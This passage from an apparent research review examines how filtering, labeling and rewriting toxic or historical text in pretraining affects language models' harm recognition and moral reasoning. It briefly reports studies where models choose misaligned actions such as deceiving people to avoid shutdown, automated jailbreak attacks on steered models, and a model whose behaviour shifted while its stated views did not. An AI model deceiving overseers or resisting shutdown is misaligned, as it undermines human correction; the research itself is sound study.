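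As the share of 4chan text rose, the base models became steadily better at classifying ToxiGen statements as toxic or non-toxic. Li and colleagues then tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a model's activations. They trained a probe on each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens), using 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human labels. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. This average gain was small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

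They also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model and counted about six toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan text. The clean model's list includes the dated terms "negro" and "Jap", while the other model's includes "stupid", "worst", "Jew" and "Jews". Although "Jew" and "Jews" name a group and are not toxic words, their closeness to the toxicity direction suggests that the model had partly learned whom 4chan's users attack. This could help it flag hateful posts but also lead it to flag harmless ones about the same people.

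In the main experiment, Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and used Perspective API to score the models' responses from 0 to 100. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. To check for side effects, they measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse prediction.

| Treatment | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
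|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. Under weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, with almost the same loss. The pattern was similar on RealToxicityPrompts, where the untreated 4chan model had a toxicity score of 46.1, compared with 31.2 for the clean model. Under weak steering, the scores fell to 20.1 for the 4chan model and 24.8 for the clean model.

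The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text. Above that share, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues warn that a 25% share is exaggerated and do not recommend it. They add that developers would have to find the best amount for their own models by experiment.

### Two kinds of post-training

Developers don't usually control their assistants by steering, so the last two rows of the table matter more for models in everyday use. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the model with 10% 4chan text scored only 1.7 points lower than the clean one. After direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, the gap was 11.4 points. The DPO gap was larger on RealToxicityPrompts, where the model with 4chan text scored 13.0 and the clean one scored 29.7.

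The way DPO works may explain the difference. Its training data consists of prompts with two answers, one of which a grader preferred. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The second term rewards the model for making the worse answer less likely. Supervised fine-tuning has no such term and only makes good answers more likely. A model that represents toxicity clearly may therefore benefit more from DPO, because its representation captures what the worse answers have in common. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

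Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text. All six then went through identical post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. DPO then lowered every copy's refusal score, by 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on ordinary web text and 24.0 for the copy trained on safety text.

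The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those replies. Another copy of the model, trained on general prose about norms and how AI models should behave, gained little or no protection. It may therefore matter that the bad example and the objection to it appear together, as they do in Weld's book and in the full report of *Dred Scott*. But Lu and colleagues measured only refusals, and a model can refuse a request without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

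The safety text helped only if it came last in pretraining. Its protection also almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens followed trillions of tokens of earlier training instead of 49 billion. Old books and newspapers are normally scattered through a corpus and make up a small part of it, so they might have no such effect.

Both experiments suggest that if researchers test for damage from filtering by comparing two models straight after supervised fine-tuning, they could miss a difference that appears only after preference training.

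### How far to trust the 4chan result

Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Few developers would accept that, but the 4chan model was also much less toxic than the clean model when their losses were similar. Medium steering of the 4chan model produced a toxicity score of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model produced 19.8 at 2.88.

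Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts to it, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. Any improvement could in principle come from having more text of any kind. They compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and found scores between 31.2% and 32.8%, but they don't report steering results at equal token counts. Still, it would be odd if 10% more text of any kind made toxicity so much easier to remove.

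A more serious limit is that these models knew very little, judging by those MMLU scores (guessing gives 25%). They could sort statements into toxic and non-toxic, but they couldn't usefully explain why Curtis disagreed with Taney. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on roughly a thousand times as much text. If 0.2% of a corpus that size were toxic, the share of documents Meta found to be toxic in the data for Llama 2, the toxic part would come to 48 billion tokens, more than Li and colleagues' entire training set. A large model might therefore see enough toxic text to represent it clearly, even after filtering. That depends on whether the share or the absolute amount of toxic text matters, which the experiments so far don't settle.

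The explanation is also less secure than the result. Li and colleagues measured entanglement in the toy model but only probe accuracy in the Olmo models, and a probe can detect a concept accurately even when the concept's direction overlaps with others. The model may instead have learned to recognize the slang and rhythm of 4chan posts. Steering might then work by pushing the model away from that style, even if the model has no better representation of what makes the posts hateful. The improvement on ToxiGen is evidence against this, since its machine-written sentences do not look much like 4chan posts, but it does not rule it out.

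Perspective API scored the output, so a low score shows only that a model has stopped writing crude abuse. The model might still express contempt in polite language.

Li and colleagues also tested the models with an automated attack that searches for prompts that can break a model's defenses. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. With 200 requests, that gap could easily be due to chance.

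### Later evidence for and against

No published study appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment. The most closely related studies from 2025 and 2026 change the pretraining data in other ways.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding as consistent with its own. In its experiments, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's conduct more than filtering out discussions of badly behaved ones. This supports the view that filtering alone has a limited effect, but it doesn't show that bad examples help, because the added documents were good examples.

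In contrast, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduced toxic output by estimating which training tokens promote it and suppressing their influence during training. Toxicity fell to as little as a tenth of an untreated model's and a third of the level achieved by methods such as DPO. A developer whose only aim is clean output can therefore suppress toxic text as well as add it. However, these figures measure what models write, whereas the harm Longpre and colleagues found was to models' ability to recognize toxic text.

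*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence on whether small models are a fair guide to large ones. It compared applying an alignment method from the first token of pretraining with applying it only in a later phase. On harder tests, the advantage of starting early grew as the models received more pretraining, which suggests that small experiments may understate the effect of pretraining data. On resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), the advantage did not grow, and the later phase alone was enough. A small effect at a billion parameters could therefore grow or stay small in a larger model, depending on the ability tested.

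### What 4chan cannot stand in for

Toxicity detection is only one part of harm recognition, which is only one of the three abilities at issue. None of these experiments tested whether a model could explain how a moral view changed or judge a person from the past. The 4chan text is also recent rather than historical. It is openly abusive and written largely to shock, whereas Fitzhugh wrote as a friend of the poor and Taney wrote as a judge. A model could learn to recognize the insults on 4chan and still mistake Fitzhugh's *Cannibals All!* for a humane book.

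Skill at detecting toxicity seems to have some connection with wider moral skills. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a classifier trained to label both hate speech and the moral concerns in a text, such as care or fairness. Training on hate speech helped it tell whether a text upheld or violated a moral value. The classifier also detected hate speech better than a Llama model fine-tuned without moral labels. This shows that the two kinds of training can reinforce each other, but because people supplied the labels, it doesn't show whether a model would learn either skill from raw text.

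### Filters that leave real ignorance

Filtering has much clearer effects when it targets a technical subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter simply removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents.

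Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that did not show the answers side by side, and on that version the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtered models stayed largely ignorant through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed. Their scores on other subjects, including law, history and philosophy, did not noticeably fall.

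Despite its ignorance, a filtered model answered questions about a biology abstract well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it the abstract. A model that had never read a proslavery tract might likewise cope with one if the user supplied it along with a good history of the period. But judging a persuasive tract is harder than answering the biology questions, which were easy for anyone who had the abstract.

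Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge more precisely. A classifier marked individual tokens as medical, and training skipped those tokens while keeping the rest of the document. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest model size, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 as much computation as the filtered model to predict medical text equally well. Compared with a model trained with whole documents removed, it needed about 1/30 as much. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models still used medical words, but usually wrongly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

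Rathi and Radford also tested whether the filtered models could recognize medical text despite knowing little about medicine. Probes on these models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models are worse at recognizing toxicity. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks differ. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filtered model can recognize medical text just by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words that the model has seen many times in harmless sentences, so the model can't recognize it that way.

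O'Brien and colleagues instead distinguish between knowledge and propensities. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write insults or go along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. They suspect that bad data can produce good models only where propensities are concerned. In support, they tested filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found them not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. The distinction is a hypothesis that fits the results so far, but no one has yet tested both kinds of filtering on the same model.

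### Which parts of moral reasoning are like biology

A filter probably can't remove a general sense of right and wrong from training data, because people praise, blame, apologize and complain in almost every kind of writing. Yu and colleagues found moral directions in base models, which is consistent with this. But they didn't vary the training data, so their work can't show how much text a developer could remove before those directions weakened.

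*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked for the sources of OLMo-2-32B's moral answers by using a tool to match phrases in the model's output to phrases in its public training data. Matches were sparse and appeared mostly in the explanations rather than the final decisions, which suggests that the model did not copy its verdicts from particular passages. The tool finds only shared wording, so it would miss arguments that the model had absorbed and reworded.

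Other parts of moral reasoning look more like biology because they depend on precise facts, some of which appear in very few documents. Explaining why Curtis thought Taney was wrong requires knowing where free Black men could vote when the Constitution was ratified. Judging a minor official in 1850 fairly may require knowing what the local newspapers were printing that year. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering would do more damage to a model's ability to reason about moral change and avoid anachronism than to its ability to recognize that slavery was wrong.

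A few fragments may be enough for a model to learn about famous cases. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, whose training data was supposed to be English, picked up some basic French from sentences occasionally quoted on English pages. A model could similarly learn the outline of the proslavery argument from quotations, if the filter left them in.

The medical probes suggest that filtering could also do subtler damage. A filtered model might recognize that a text defends slavery but confuse the different defenses. Fitzhugh's claim that slavery protects the poor, a theologian's appeal to scripture and a doctor's theory of racial difference need different replies. A model that confused them could correctly reject each one but be unable to explain what was wrong with it. The comparison with medicine is loose, since no toxicity filter removes every token about slavery, but researchers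 could test for this confusion with the same kind of probe.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

No direct test appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who trained models on the Pile with one source removed at a time. The Pile's book collection includes classics from before 1919, and its legal collection includes judicial opinions.

Removing all the books, about 7% of the data, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3%, toxic generation by 6.2% and question answering by 2.7%. Removing a similar amount of web text, taken from links that Reddit users recommended, lowered identification by 1.5%. Removing the slightly larger legal collection lowered identification by only 0.4%. These changes are all small enough to be noise, and removing books did not have a clearly different effect from removing web pages. The experiment can't isolate the effect of historical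 text because it removed modern books as well as old ones, and none of the tests measured moral judgment about the past.

Longpre and colleagues also found that the date of pretraining text can matter. They trained four models on web snapshots from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on dated news stories, tweets and scientific papers. Each year of mismatch between the snapshot and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after the models had trained on examples from the same year as the test. Newer models did worse on older material, which they call a "presentist" bias. The tests spanned about a decade and involved tasks such as identifying a news article's publisher, which is very different from judging the nineteenth century. The effect was also much weaker in models with only 20 million parameters, so researchers who test only very small models might miss it.

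Many university laboratories could afford a direct test at the scale Li and colleagues used, since each of their training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. But their model barely beats guessing on MMLU, which makes it poorly suited to questions about moral change. A model like O'Brien and colleagues' would be better, though training it would take about 170 times as much computation, assuming computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The experiment would also need a corpus with plenty of old writing, because removing objectionable historical text from a corpus that contains hardly any would show nothing.

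## Training experiments that label, rewrite or answer harmful text

Besides keeping or deleting harmful text, a developer can label it, have a language model rewrite it to remove offensive words or explain the harm, or leave it unchanged and add documents that set a better example. Researchers have tried all of these methods on modern text, and Catherine Arnett and colleagues have proposed an alternative to deletion for historical text. Apparently nobody has measured how these methods affect moral reasoning about the past, but we can work out what evidence each would preserve about what people believed and how they argued.

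A passage from Fitzhugh's *Cannibals All!* makes a good test. Fitzhugh argues that enslaved people were better off than free laborers. He writes that enslaved children, the old and the sick do no work and still have "all the comforts and necessaries of life provided for them", while the free laborer works longer and harder for less. The passage uses the word "negro" but contains no open abuse.

### Attaching a label

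Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on labeled text. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. One method, MEDA, put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of samples that scored 0.5 or more and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of samples that scored below 0.1. The other, INST, used plain sentences such as "This is a toxic post." Samples that scored in between, and some of those that scored higher or lower, got no label.

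When the researchers later put the non-toxic INST label in front of a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was about 61% lower than with an untreated model. Replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones lowered that chance by only 17%. Most of INST's advantage disappeared without the label in the prompt.

Labels did not clearly beat filtering at harm recognition. On four tests of detecting offensive or biased text, the filtered models improved by 2.5% on average and the INST models by 1.3%. In a separate comparison, Prabhumoye and colleagues removed the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. The two filters also differed in whether they removed samples or whole documents, so the reason for the different results is uncertain. Longpre and colleagues didn't replace what they filtered either, so some of the damage they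 found might come from how they filtered. Still, the first filter's result is evidence that removing toxic text need not make a model worse at recognizing it.

A label would preserve every word of Fitzhugh's passage, but it might be wrong, since Perspective API could give his courteous prose a lower toxicity score than an angry reply by Douglass. One label also covers 2,000 tokens, enough for both a claim and its rebuttal. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier's errors would affect their method. For old text, a label giving the date, the place and the author's side in the dispute would probably be more useful than a toxicity score.

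Li and colleagues later used both kinds of label as baselines in their 4chan experiment. *Safety Pretraining* builds on the labeling idea with a pipeline that inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a method called SafeBeam compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. After further training on math problems, a model trained with the marker throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained with it only during fine-tuning.

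### Reading a passage without learning to write it

A model trained on labeled text still gets practice in writing the toxic parts. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, removed that practice by changing what training rewards. A classifier flags the risky tokens, and the model then trains to reduce

loss = −(sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens), over the unflagged tokens only)

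The model can use the flagged tokens to predict the text that follows, but it isn't trained to predict the flagged tokens themselves. A stricter version also penalizes the model for giving them a high probability.

The researchers tested this on OLMo 1B by replacing about 5% of its last four billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Compared with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents, the resulting models wrote less toxic text, and probes on them detected toxic comments better. Training only on the harmless sentences from those documents did not improve detection, so the improvement seems to come from the toxic sentences and not from familiarity with Reddit. This supports the case for exposure more directly than the 4chan experiment does.

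How well this would work for Fitzhugh depends on the text around the flagged passage. If a hostile review quotes him, the model would learn to predict the reviewer's answer without learning to produce the quoted claim. In *Cannibals All!* itself, the next unflagged sentence is also Fitzhugh's, so the model would learn to continue his argument.

A model must also be able to state an old argument to explain why people gave it up, and this kind of training might make that harder. Wang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because models they trained on documents about invented entities could answer questions about those entities while avoiding their names. However, the stricter version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, and with old books it might push a model away from nineteenth-century prose in general.

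### Replacing the offensive words

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, built a pipeline that rewrites toxic text while trying to keep its meaning. A language model receives the text with an instruction to make it non-toxic. A smaller model, which the researchers trained on hate speech, runs alongside it. Where the smaller model gives a word a much higher probability than the main model does, the pipeline makes that word less likely. It produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest

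score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

A classifier scores toxicity, and similarity measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original. In the main experiments λ was 0.5, which weights the two equally.

Suppose one rewrite of Fitzhugh only changes "negro slaves" to "enslaved people", with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.95. Another turns the passage into a plea to look after the old and the sick, with a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.60. The pipeline keeps the first because it scores 0.95 and the second scores about 0.80. The first rewrite leaves the defense of slavery intact, but now a Virginia lawyer of 1857 uses a term that historians came to prefer only in recent decades. A model trained on many such rewrites would get a false idea of how slavery's defenders spoke, which would make it harder for the model to avoid anachronism.

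Rewriting could damage antislavery writing more than proslavery writing. Frederick Douglass quoted his enslavers' abuse to show what they were like, and a pipeline that softened the quotations would make the enslavers seem kinder. Shao and colleagues warn that their method can weaken tone, sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric, all of which antislavery writers relied on. In his 1852 speech about the Fourth of July, Douglass said that the times called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

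The method reduces toxic output. The researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best rival methods lowered it to 0.42. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.59 to 0.16. The models also became more repetitive. In GPT2-XL's output, the number of different two-word sequences relative to length fell by about half. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, dropped by one to four points across the four models.

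Shao and colleagues suggest using the rewritten text for pretraining too, but did not pretrain a model on it. They measured what the models wrote but not whether the models could still recognize hate speech, so their results do not show whether rewriting avoids the loss of recognition that Longpre and colleagues found with filtering.

### Turning harmful text into lessons

*Safety Pretraining* aims to explain harmful text as well as clean it up. Its classifiers score each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrites documents that score 1 to 3 into formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child. Most of the instructions specify an audience of middle-school students. They require the model to keep the main ideas, explain why sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context.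 The rewrites total more than 100 billion tokens.

One of the published examples is a rewrite of a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original page says that the postcard shows two of the Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of "people hanging from trees". The parent explains that lynchings are a very painful part of the country's history and connects them to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

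The paper prints only the opening of this conversation, and that opening omits the city, the date, the race of the victims and the souvenirs. It also adds an error, since the mob hanged the three men from a light pole. The omitted sentence about souvenirs is probably the most valuable for moral history, because it shows that people bought pictures of a lynching and were not ashamed to own them. The parent's explanation would fit almost any racist crime in any period.

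Fitzhugh's passage would probably score 3, the level for stereotypes and prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent. A rewrite might have a parent explain that a man once claimed enslaved people were happy, that this was false, and that people said such things to excuse slavery. This could help a model recognize the claim as harmful. It would help less with reasoning about moral change, because every sentence must be safe on its own, so the rewrite can't state Fitzhugh's argument as he did. The model also might not learn the correction reliably. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mayne and colleagues on how models can fail to learn negations in training documents.

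The pipeline handles documents that score 4 or 5 differently. It first turns them into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses and explains why. It then turns the dialogues into short "moral education" articles, with instructions to focus on the ethical principle rather than the particular exchange. These two rewrites probably remove most of the information about who wrote a historical text, when, and why.

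The scoring rules could also flag writing by many opponents of slavery. In the worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government scores 4. In 1843 Henry Highland Garnet, a minister who had escaped from slavery as a child, wrote in an address to enslaved Americans, "Let your motto be resistance!" His speech would probably score at least 4, and the pipeline would replace it with an assistant's refusal. A brief mention of politics, religion or a controversial topic scores at least 2, so the pipeline would also rewrite most old newspapers and sermons.

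### Safe text alone, and safe text with lessons

*Safety Pretraining* compared models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, each model received the same post-training, which included safety examples, and was then fine-tuned on school math problems. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless. The middle column below shows the share of harmful requests that the models complied with after this fine-tuning, and the last column shows their average score on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

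| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe text and rewrites | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Safe text, rewrites and refusals | 25.1% | not listed |
| Safe text, rewrites, refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often than the one trained on raw text. According to *Safety Pretraining*, it had never seen unsafe patterns and so didn't learn how to respond to them. This agrees with the finding that exposure to toxic text makes toxic output easier to suppress. But the gap is only five percentage points, and a lack of exposure doesn't always have this effect. Rathi and Radford report that models trained without medical tokens could still be aligned on medical topics.

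Adding the rewrites had a larger effect. This supports teaching a model about harm, but it isn't evidence for keeping the original harmful text, since the rewrites replaced it. It is also unclear whether the rewrites needed to come from harmful text, because no model in the comparison received the same amount of new educational text on harmless subjects.

The standard tests give little support to the paper's warning that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge. The models trained on raw text and on safe text have almost identical average scores. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the raw model scored 35.2%, the safe-only model 34.6% and the model with rewrites 33.0%, so the rewrites did not restore any lost facts there. None of the nine tests covers how people once defended practices that are now condemned, so a model could lose that knowledge without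 its scores changing.

### When to introduce the lessons

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when a model first sees this material. They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One saw the rewrites and refusals from the start, two began with safe text alone and switched after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the fourth saw only safe text throughout.

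With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After fine-tuning on math problems, switching at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, which relies on the marker for unsafe text, including the new material from the start worked better. Starting early also made it easier for probes to separate safe from harmful text in the models' activations, especially when the training data included the marker.

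A model that switched earlier also saw more of the new material, so the effects of timing and quantity are mixed together. Sam and colleagues respond that more of this material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. That answer is fair for refusals but not for the probes, which come closest to measuring harm recognition. Probe results were better the earlier a model switched, and therefore the more new material it saw.

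In this experiment, unlike the earlier one, training only on safe text seemed to reduce the model's factual knowledge. The model trained on rewrites from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, and the one trained without them scored 6.0%. The two papers used similar models and data, and it is unclear why their results differ.

Sam and colleagues compare their approach to how children learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. A developer could put modern histories of slavery early in pretraining and Fitzhugh later, so that the model already had the concepts to interpret him. But these experiments changed when the model saw rewrites and refusals, and placing original proslavery tracts late might just make the model more likely to imitate them.

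### Adding examples of good conduct

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether removing bad examples or adding good ones works better. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an aligned action, which fits what its developers and users intend, and a tempting but misaligned one, such as deceiving people to avoid a shutdown.

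In a set of test scenarios, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining data, reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The researchers had based the documents on these scenarios, so they also tested the models on a second set that the documents didn't cover. The three models chose the misaligned action in 40%, 22% and 6% of those cases, respectively.

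The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Combining the filter with the added documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone. If the same were true of historical text, a developer who added good examples would have little reason to delete Fitzhugh's passage and could leave it unchanged.

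The added documents often describe an AI system that considers the misaligned action and then decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained very little text about AI systems either considering such actions or rejecting them. This may be why adding documents worked much better than filtering, although the experiment did not separate the effect of describing the misaligned option from the effect of showing an AI reject it.

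Baines and colleagues found that this kind of training can be fragile. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on invented documents about a shipping dispatcher that assigns crews according to a fair charter instead of choosing the cheapest. After fine-tuning on cases where the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored the cheapest crew instead, the rate fell to 13%. But the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking only for its views would not have revealed the change.

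These experiments are only an analogy for historical text. Documents about an AI system describe how something like the model behaves, and the test scenarios then give the model the role of an AI system. Historical text may describe people such as Virginia planters, whose role the model is not normally given. The experiments also measured choices between two actions, not the ability to explain why a moral view changed.

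Invented documents can set an example for an AI system, but they aren't evidence about the past. If a developer trained a model on a million invented stories about planters who had a crisis of conscience and freed everyone they enslaved, the model would learn that such planters were common. It might then blame other planters too readily. There were a few real cases, such as Robert Carter III of Virginia, who began freeing about 500 people in 1791. A developer could repeat Carter's own papers in the training data instead of inventing stories, but enough repetition would make him look typical too.

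## Audits of how filters treat marginalized groups and their dialects

Testimony from people who were wronged may be the old text most worth keeping, but a filter can keep it only if it can distinguish accounts of abuse from abusive text. Researchers have studied how filters treat the modern equivalent, web text by and about groups that face discrimination. Most of this work measures what filters delete, which is the first step in the argument that filtering harms moral reasoning. A few experiments also measure what a model loses when it is trained on the filtered text.

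### Why classifiers flag harmless text

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labeled toxic or harmless. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe two problems with those labels. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often among the toxic examples. The crowdworkers who label the comments are also often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake harmless comments written in it for toxic ones. Maarten Sap and colleagues gave early evidence of the second problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019).

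The first problem arises even if every label is correct. A very simple classifier could give each word a weight:

weight(word) = log(share of toxic comments with the word / share of harmless comments with the word)

Suppose "Muslim" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by six. If one comment in 20 is toxic, a classifier that considers each word separately would give a remark that the writer's neighbor is Muslim a 24% chance of being toxic, up from 5%, assuming its other words are neutral. Real classifiers take context into account, but they can also overestimate the toxicity of a harmless comment because it names a group. Accounts of discrimination are especially likely to be misjudged this way because they have to name the group that suffers it.

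### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4, the web collection used in several of the training experiments. C4's makers discarded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the rule excludes any page quoting the Nineteenth Amendment, which in 1920 barred US states from denying the vote "on account of sex".

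Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its word blocklist. Their counts imply that the blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word, and a whole book would have even more.

In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among documents that mentioned an identity, the list was most likely to remove those that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of these and found that 22% of the ones mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of the ones mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the documents they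 read were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary discussion.

Dodge and colleagues measured the effect on dialects with a classifier, trained on tweets and census data, that assigned each document to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

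Later work makes the 42% figure harder to interpret. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect classifier over 12 open pretraining corpora and asked three native speakers to check a sample of its matches in C4. The speakers saw features of the dialect in 45% of the documents with the lowest classifier confidence, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the blocklist was partly removing junk. It also removed many texts that the speakers thought stereotyped Black people, although they rarely agreed on which texts did.

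The dialect would be rare in C4 even without the list. Deas and colleagues classified 0.11% of documents as African American English without the list and 0.07% with it. In the other large corpora intended for general training, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. Deas and colleagues suggest that a developer's choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since, for example, transcripts of everyday speech are seldom available online.

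The text that remains after filtering may also misrepresent the people who speak the dialect. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect to sell things. A model trained on C4 would learn from few accounts that the dialect's speakers wrote about their own lives, mixed with about as many imitations.

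### Which writing quality filters favor

Developers now rely more on trained classifiers than on word lists, which are crude. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents, and 13 of the filters scored White Mainstream English higher on average than African American English.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy of the quality filter that OpenAI had used on GPT-3's web data. The original filter was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They used the copy to estimate the probability that each of 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers was high quality. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher.

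Each effect is small, but they add up. Doubling local home values is associated with a rise of one percentage point in a newspaper's average score, and so is having 17 percentage points more adults with degrees. A school of 2,000 students might be in a fully urban county where half the adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Based on the coefficients that Gururangan and colleagues report, its newspaper would score about 14 points higher than that of a 250-student school in a fully rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. But all the features in their model together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

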